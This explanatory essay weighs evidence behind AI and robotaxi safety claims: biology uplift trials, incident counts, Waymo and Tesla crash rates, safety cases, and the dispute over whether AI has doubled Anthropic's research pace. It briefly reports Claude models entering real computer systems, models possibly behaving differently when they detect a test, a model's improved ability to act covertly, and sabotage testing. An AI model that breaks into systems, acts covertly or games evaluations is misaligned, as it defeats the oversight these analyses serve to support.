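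The trial is weaker evidence about a skilled attacker with a 2026 model. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model before the trial ended. By June 2026, Anthropic thought its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

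Repeating such a trial for every new model would be impractical. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, about 22,600 paid hours in total, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A cheaper design asks people to write a laboratory protocol and has graders look for mistakes. In one such trial, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's notes on the Mythos Preview system card (*Section 2*). But this design also leaves out the laboratory work.

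Anthropic's exercise for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 used experts. thezvi quotes the system card's results for two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

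The time savings rest on estimates of what people could have done without the model, not on measurements from a control group. Such estimates can easily be wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants without a model became more convinced over the weeks that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it had helped.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but complains that nobody outside knows what result would have crossed it. The threshold decision depends heavily on exercises like this one. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failure to give experts and non-experts good judgement, ideas and technical guidance. If a later model overcomes these weaknesses, most of the case goes with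 them.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases record harms that have happened. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and press reports, contained 1,200 incidents by October 2025. The OECD runs a similar monitor. These databases cost much less than laboratory trials, and they can reveal kinds of harm that no benchmark covers.

Raw counts are a poor measure of risk, though. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count combines how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much people use the system, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. An invented chatbot shows how this can mislead:

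| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful incidents per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Share reported | 10% | 40% |
| Reports in the database | 10 | 60 |

Reports rise sixfold, but incidents rise by only half, and each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. The reported rate per million conversations still doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, because dividing by conversations corrects for growth in use but not for better reporting.

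Good denominators are also rare. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues could use the miles that companies report to California's vehicle department. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), they had to use the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and gave older bookmarks less weight. A bookmark doesn't show that anyone used the tool, let alone for fraud. For a chatbot, the number of conversations usually has to come from the developer, as with OpenAI's published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis.

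Press reports are also slow. The driverless-car incidents in the database took an average of 170 days to appear. Abraham and colleagues therefore propose that expert panels use the data to place each kind of harm in a phase, such as "rare", "rapidly expanding" or "endemic", rather than calculate an exact risk. Health agencies did much the same with incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The panels would need to be careful. Four days after a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as a default business model, a *Guardian* headline presented the claim as the finding of a study.

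Mandatory reporting reduces dependence on journalists. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, but it doesn't collect the miles driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts more than 2,400 reported crashes for cars with driver assistance between July 2021 and November 2023, and nearly 340 for fully automated ones. Most of the cars with driver assistance were Teslas, which probably reflects the size of Tesla's fleet more than the risk per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats such reports as a way to notice safety problems, and considers studies that adjust for exposure stronger evidence for comparisons.

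### Waymo's crashes per million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers the most complete record of this kind. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo takes the crashes that it has to report to NHTSA and divides them by its miles. For comparison, it calculates a human crash rate from police reports and traffic data for the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The results include crashes that other drivers caused:

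| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few cases, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

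The human benchmark affects the result as much as Waymo's own record. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities. Waymo also raises the human figure because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

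Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also requires counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, while a crash between two human drivers counts as one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and only the second figure is comparable with a robotaxi fleet's record.

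The comparison still doesn't adjust for time of day, because Waymo lacks the data, and the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to rural highways or snowstorms.

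Waymo has an obvious interest in the outcome, but outsiders can check much of the work. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the mileage data and match each crash to NHTSA's records. An early peer-reviewed study, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. In a later one covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars without using mileage, so it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. Its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections that Waymo found.

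### Why Tesla's figures are disputed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a different product because a human driver has to supervise it. Tesla's executives claimed that it was up to ten times safer than human driving, and later that it was about seven times safer. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 considered the statistics misleading marketing.

Part of the problem is that Tesla counted its own crashes in which airbags deployed, but compared them with national data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot system travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, down from ten times in Tesla's comparison.

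Tesla argues that the tow-away data are the closest federal match to what it calls major collisions, because most crashes in the main police-reported sample involve only property damage. This is a fair reason to reject that sample, but the tow-away data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used that information to make a closer comparison.

The average Tesla is also much newer than the average American vehicle (4.1 years old against 12.8), and newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla's better argument compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. On its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD. That would mean travelling about 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions, which is far less than seven times but would still be a large improvement.

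Even this comparison has a weakness, because drivers decide when to use FSD, and research suggests that people often switch such systems off in difficult traffic. The mix of roads also affects the result. Suppose that FSD and human drivers both crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and twice per million in cities. If 64% of FSD's miles but only 30% of human miles are on highways, FSD will have 1.04 crashes per million miles and humans 1.55. FSD would look a third safer even though the two have the same crash rate on each kind of road. Tesla now reports highway and other driving separately, but the federal data don't, so Tesla estimates the national split from its own manually driven cars.

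A change in the mix of highway and non-highway miles can also make a system look worse over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analysis of federal crash reports, notes that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. With the invented crash rates above, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 9%.

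Some crashes may be missing from Tesla's figures. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore not count a crash against FSD if the driver took over from the failing system six seconds before impact. Tesla also acknowledges that a lost connection or damaged equipment can prevent a car from transmitting crash data, which is most likely in the worst crashes. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the published figures support no useful conclusion. That seems right for the claim that FSD is seven times safer, although the figures don't show that FSD is dangerous either.

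### One crash record, several conclusions

The choice of baseline can greatly change a safety comparison, as it did for Tesla's robotaxis. By early 2026 they had crashed 14 times in roughly 800,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported a crash rate nearly four times that of human drivers. Eight days later, Fortune (2026) reported a rate eight times that of human drivers, assuming that the average American crashes once every 500,000 miles.

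Fortune's baseline seems to count police-reported crashes rather than crashed vehicles. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would have had 2.6 crashes over the same distance, which makes Tesla's rate about five times as high. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes to police. Including those would lower the ratio to about 2.4. That ratio may still overstate Tesla's relative crash rate, because robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that a private driver might ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

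Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 24 times by September 2026 in nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor on board, or about once every 80,000 miles, according to Motorhead. A remote human operator was driving in three of those crashes. Motorhead mentions one crash that caused an injury. At Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's robotaxis might look worse than humans on all crashes but better on injuries. However, one injury crash is too little evidence to conclude this, and the routes were different.

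Independent researchers would need more detail to do better. Samaa TV reports that Tesla long withheld descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, until NHTSA released them for all 17 crashes reported at the time. But Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in federal records that were still partly redacted.

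### What insurers and other road users want

Insurance claims provide a measure of harm that doesn't depend on whether the police attended a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with the latest human-driven cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's use of newer cars explains little of the difference. However, these were liability claims, which depend partly on who was at fault and whether anyone sought compensation, so they are a better guide to what an insurer will pay than to how many people get hurt.

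David Zuby, research chief of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, wants other companies to follow Waymo in publishing both crashes and miles driven. In a June 2026 letter, US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make this compulsory, and to require data on fleet size, road type and driving conditions, as well as the method behind any public safety claim (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA has described its reporting rule as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and the senators want that gap closed.

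People outside the car can also be harmed or endangered without a crash. For example, a crash rate does not count a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it. The senators want companies to report interference with emergency crews, sudden stops, traffic violations, and incidents involving school buses, pedestrians or cyclists. The Dawn Project, a campaign group, has run television advertisements showing Teslas that fail to stop for school buses.

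### When waiting for accidents takes too long

Outcome data arrive only after people have been hurt, and rare outcomes take a long time to measure. At the human rate of 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a death before luck became an unlikely explanation for its record. The software may change many times over that distance. Waymo therefore uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against its crash record. A later check could not prevent the harm from a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic.

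Supporters of outcome data reply that near misses are much more common than accidents and can give an earlier warning. Companies already collect data on them. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that a team in California reviewed footage of cars that had nearly hit pedestrians, and that screens in a Utah office displayed how many miles FSD drove between human interventions. The senators' proposal would give the regulator access to some of this information.

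Near misses and other leading indicators are useful for forecasting only if their relationship to serious harm is fairly stable. Waymo's data suggest it may not be. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would predict ten serious ones, but there were only three. The ratio overestimates serious crashes in this case, but it would underestimate them for a system that handled minor hazards well and failed badly in unusual ones.

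Some evidence of this kind exists for AI models too. The four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems revealed a weakness before it caused a much larger loss. For biological weapons, a leading indicator could be how far novices get through a laboratory procedure. Hong and colleagues' participants got further with a model, though they didn't finish more often. But nobody knows how many people who get further would eventually succeed. thezvi expects some future model to suddenly increase what attackers can do, and doubts that Anthropic's exercises will reveal this in advance.

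## Judging a disputed safety claim when the evidence is weak

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has a record of the harm it causes. The case for release therefore depends on tests, and it usually goes like this:

1. The tests cover the hazards that matter.
2. The testers drew out the best the model can do.
3. The results fall below a threshold.
4. A model below that threshold poses an acceptable risk.
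5. So the company can safely release the model.

The conclusion is reasonable if all four premises hold. But a company can publish accurate scores without giving anyone much reason to believe the premises. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic listed test results, many of them high, but mostly didn't explain why those results meant that a model was safe. He had published this by early June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4.

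To check a safety claim, Batalis (2026) suggests in *What Did We Actually Measure?* asking two questions about the evaluation behind it: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? Batalis, a biochemist, learned as a student to ask these questions of any scientific paper. A well-run experiment can produce a valid result that doesn't support a broader claim, so asking them isn't an attack on the evaluation.

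### Checking the premises

Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't consistently help someone through the hardest stages of making biological and other weapons. As evidence that the model lacked dangerous knowledge, the company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests. Those tests measured whether the model could choose the right answer, not whether it could help someone make a weapon. Choosing an answer can also be much easier than producing one, which Batalis illustrates by asking readers to name the capital of Laos from memory and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

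Tests that seem closer to real work can have the same problem. Batalis points out that finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence of being able to help with a failed experiment. The two abilities may overlap, but an experiment can fail for reasons other than an error in the written protocol. Tests can also miss a hazard completely, as Anthropic's did before the four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems.

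The premise that testers drew out a model's full ability is often false for mundane reasons, such as a missing tool or an answer in the wrong format. Stein-Perlman gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already scored 0.51 with the older model. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

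A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is more realistic for programming, where a user can run each version and keep the one that works. It may be too high for a novice who can't tell which of ten laboratory protocols is right.

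In the most extreme case, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's model did lack dangerous abilities and that the company therefore reached the right conclusion from bad evidence. He also admits that he cherry-picked his examples because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis, so the examples show that large errors happen but not how often.

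In 2025, it was often hard to check even whether a result fell below a threshold, because the companies didn't say where the threshold was. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges without internet access. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at such challenges, but didn't say what score would be sufficient. Anthropic had decided with Sonnet 3.7 that its version of LAB-Bench, the practical biology test, had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it placed them below the threshold on that test and didn't mention the earlier decision.

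The hardest premise to defend is that the threshold marks an acceptable risk. Stein-Perlman calls two of Anthropic's biology thresholds absurd. One reply to his article defends very high thresholds, arguing that tests exaggerate how useful models are in practice because they rarely require a long memory or learning on the job. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives this some support, since the models scored high on written tests but didn't measurably increase the number of novices who finished. A developer could reasonably set a high threshold for this reason, but it would have to make the argument and say how large it thinks the exaggeration is.

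Since 2025, several companies have stopped relying on the claim that their models can't help with biological weapons, and have added safeguards instead. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes exercises with outside experts and an assessment by METR. The lack of explanation for thresholds remains a problem, though. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 can't develop new methods of attack while carrying out cyber operations fully autonomously. Yet the model nearly reached the top score on one test of exploiting software flaws, and solved 341 of 869 tasks on another that includes some impossible tasks. thezvi asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and admits that he doesn't know how to find the right threshold either.

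### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model completes 300 trials without a failure. If the trials were independent and its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials approximates this bound well, so the UK AI Security Institute's 297 scenarios without sabotage gave nearly the same bound.

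If people then use the model three million times, a failure rate of 1% would mean 30,000 failures. The real number could also be zero, and the 300 trials are too few to tell which is right. To bring the upper bound down to 30 failures in three million uses, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. That is feasible for short prompts with an automatic grader, but not for laboratory exercises or long conversations that a person has to read.

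The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, their 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the upper bound would be close to 10%. If the model detects the test and behaves differently, the bound may not apply to real use.

### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

An upper bound on a failure rate suits faults that show up at random. Other faults, such as a tendency to sabotage one kind of research, are either present or absent. For these, it is more useful to estimate how likely the fault is to be present after the model has passed a test designed to find it. That depends on how likely the fault was before the test and how often the test would catch it.

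In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 50 (5%) have a serious hidden fault, and all 950 sound models pass a safety test. If the test catches 90% of faults, 5 faulty models also pass, so about 0.5% of the 955 passing models are faulty. If it catches only 30%, 35 faulty models pass, or about 3.6% of the 985 passing models. Passing the better test therefore cuts the chance of a fault by roughly a factor of ten, while passing the weaker one cuts it by less than a third.

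| Chance of a fault before the test | After passing a test that catches 90% | After passing a test that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 41% |

Two people can therefore agree about a test and its result but disagree about release. Someone who thought a fault very unlikely beforehand will find the clean result reassuring. Someone who thought it as likely as not will still put the chance of a fault at 9% after the better test, which is far too high if the fault could kill people.

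Running more tests helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a serious fault. Passing seven independent tests that each catch 30% of such faults would reduce that chance to about 0.4%, slightly lower than passing one test that catches 90% of them. If all seven tests miss the same faults, the last six add nothing. A company that reports passing a dozen alignment tests, all built by one team with one kind of AI auditor, may therefore have much less evidence of safety than a dozen independent tests would provide.

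Developers seldom know what share of faults their tests would catch. They can estimate this by training faults into a model and counting how many the testers find, but planted faults may be easier to detect than ones that arise on their own. Real incidents provide another check. The four involving Claude models show that Anthropic's auditing misses some serious faults, but four cases are too few to estimate how often.

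### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the argument for releasing a system so that other people can find its weak points. It begins with a main claim about that system in a particular setting, such as "this coding agent will not cause a catastrophe while working inside the company". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, explains why the evidence supports it, and lists the assumptions made. A critic can then object to a specific step.

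How the smaller claims fit together matters as much as the evidence for each. An argument gets weaker with each additional claim it needs. If it needs eight independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the chance that all eight are true is only about 66%. Adding independent backups makes an argument stronger. If any one of three independent safeguards would be enough to prevent a disaster, and each works 80% of the time, all three will fail together only 0.8% of the time.

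Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 makes separate arguments about different risks, including misalignment in high-stakes settings and the automation of research and development. The misalignment argument has eight main claims, some with subclaims. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it described only what the new model changed. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was better at acting covertly, which bears on claim 1, but judged the improvement too small to invalidate the argument. The model's greater capability also weakened claims 3.4 and 4.4, and therefore claims 3 and 4. Anthropic considered the other five main claims unchanged and thought its conclusions had more support than they needed.

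A single cause, a more capable model, weakened three of the eight claims at once, so the backups in the argument aren't fully independent. Multiplying their separate chances of failure would therefore understate the risk. thezvi likes the practice of reporting only changes but worries that, because each change looks small, a company could keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible. If ten releases in a row each raised a risk by 20%, the risk would be about six times as high, although no single release would have looked alarming.

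Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words. In February 2026, it called the catastrophic risk from its models automating research "very low", and by August it called the risk "low". Readers can see that the assessed risk has risen, but one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in ten thousand. Nobody can calculate this risk, so words are better than an exact figure such as 0.3%, which would imply knowledge that Anthropic doesn't have. A rough range would be better still, because readers could compare it with the size of the possible harm and with the company's later estimates.

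A safety case can also reach a correct conclusion from poor evidence. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

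### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

METR had said the February report overlooked a possibility, and by November 2026 that possibility was in public dispute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The concern is that a company whose models help build their successors could develop dangerous capabilities before it has prepared for them. A model can reach the threshold by fully automating the research or by doubling the rate of progress. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate the research, so the dispute is about whether it can double the rate of progress.

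In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it was plausible that the company had passed 2. METR used one of the private report's indicators to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97. In November, Anthropic again wrote, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, that it believed internal use of the model didn't double the pace of its research.

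METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the best data from the public version. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

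The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one gives the acceleration, but the answer depends on which models the calculation includes:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
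| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR had data on unreleased Anthropic models. That is a good reason to prefer METR's figure, since unreleased models are the ones Anthropic's researchers use.

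The estimate of 1.4 is harder to explain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first would make the acceleration look too large. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 but were measured as rising by 8, a later rise of 15 points a year would look like an acceleration of 1.9 instead of 1.5.

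### From faster progress to its cause

Batalis's questions are useful here. METR's measurements of how quickly Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks support the claim that the models have improved faster since October 2025. Anthropic's disputed statement is a different claim, about how much using AI has sped up its research.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace with the same 80% share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, which is above METR's best estimate but well within its interval. Anthropic's statement could therefore be true even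 if METR is right about the overall pace.

New training methods can also cause accelerations. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023 onwards, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier judged that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

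Researchers give much larger numbers when asked how much AI helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company wouldn't develop models 12 times as fast. If AI made 60% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about 2.2 times as fast. Experiments also have to wait for computing power.

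Self-reports have other problems. In a METR (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In an early-2025 trial with open-source developers, METR (2026) found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, developers who returned from the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although chance could explain both results. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be missing from the later trial. Both trials used tools from 2025, so they are weak evidence about Mythos 5.2, but they are a good reason to distrust estimates that nobody has checked against a measurement.

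People disagree even about what such a productivity gain would mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On a straightforward reading, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. According to the article, a gain that large is very unlikely.

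Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the code is no more verbose than before and that each line is worth as much, which is doubtful when a model writes it. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

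METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or language model can grade and not extend to messier work. On the other hand, the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models have become. METR's team still disagreed among themselves after seeing the internal data. But they hadn't expected a large acceleration, so the estimate isn't simply what they already believed.

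### Why thezvi thinks Anthropic is wrong

thezvi argues that Anthropic's own numbers don't support its statement about Mythos 5.2. The system card's estimate of the acceleration is apparently 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times to see how much the answer varied, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. In his view, a company with a threshold of 2 can't use these figures to rule out having reached it.

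He is right that the results don't rule out an acceleration of 2 or more. But Anthropic wrote that it *believed* the acceleration was below 2, and 68 of the 100 results are below 2. The figures also describe overall progress, while the statement is about the effect of using one model. METR's highest estimate includes a newer model than Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's statement is therefore more likely true than false, but it is still a poor basis for assuming that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

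thezvi also suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below the threshold, because METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. This is speculation. Companies change models before release for many reasons, and he gives no direct evidence of this one.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's formal position on the earlier models is more cautious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR also concluded that the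 public report in August understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism seems fair, because Anthropic's private version mentioned the possibility of exceeding 2 and its public statement of "not yet" did not.

The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold after all. It announced this in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* enough acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. This doesn't contradict the system card, which was about the effect of a current model, but anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position.

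Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Who should have to prove their case

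METR's data give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration, so they can't prove whether it is above or below the threshold of 2. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The threshold applies if Anthropic has to show that the acceleration is below 2, but not if its critics have to show that it is above.

The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the models, data and staff to run better tests. It also profits from a release, while other people bear much of the risk. If critics had to prove danger, a developer would gain from testing badly, because vague results would never be enough to stop a release. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to test well, because better measurements make it easier to show that a safe model is safe.

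The case against requiring proof of safety is that nobody can prove the absence of danger. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure, and a critic could still object that the trials left out something important. Strictly applied, the rule would block harmless models along with dangerous ones, and people would lose the help the harmless ones could have given them. Someone would also have to judge the proof. One reply to Stein-Perlman's article says his argument is circular until somebody decides what counts as a good evaluation.

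Stein-Perlman wants companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, which he thinks should be easy. Better elicitation and real accountability would be harder. A company could meet the easier demands without proving that anything is safe, so the impossibility of proof doesn't excuse ignoring them.

How much proof to require should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If the 32 refits out of 100 are taken as a 32% chance that the acceleration has reached 2, Anthropic should apply the stricter requirements whenever wrongly leaving them out would be more than about twice as bad as applying them needlessly (0.68 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 2.1). If the chance were only 5%, leaving them out would have to be more than 19 times as bad. A 32% chance of having crossed a threshold meant as an early warning is easily enough to justify extra security work that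 takes some money and a few weeks. Cancelling a useful model would be a much greater loss, so justifying it would take either stronger evidence or a worse possible outcome.

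## What changes when safety metrics are unpublished

A safety metric is proprietary if the company that computes it doesn't publish all of its data, method and results. Such a metric can still be accurate, and a fully published benchmark can be useless, but each thing a company withholds removes a particular way of finding mistakes. For example, most people who followed the dispute over the pace of Anthropic's research couldn't check either side's figures, because Anthropic had redacted the best data from METR's public report.

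### What a company can withhold

Imagine a company that says its chatbot responds well to 95% of people in a mental health crisis. It could keep five kinds of information to itself:

| What the company withholds | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|
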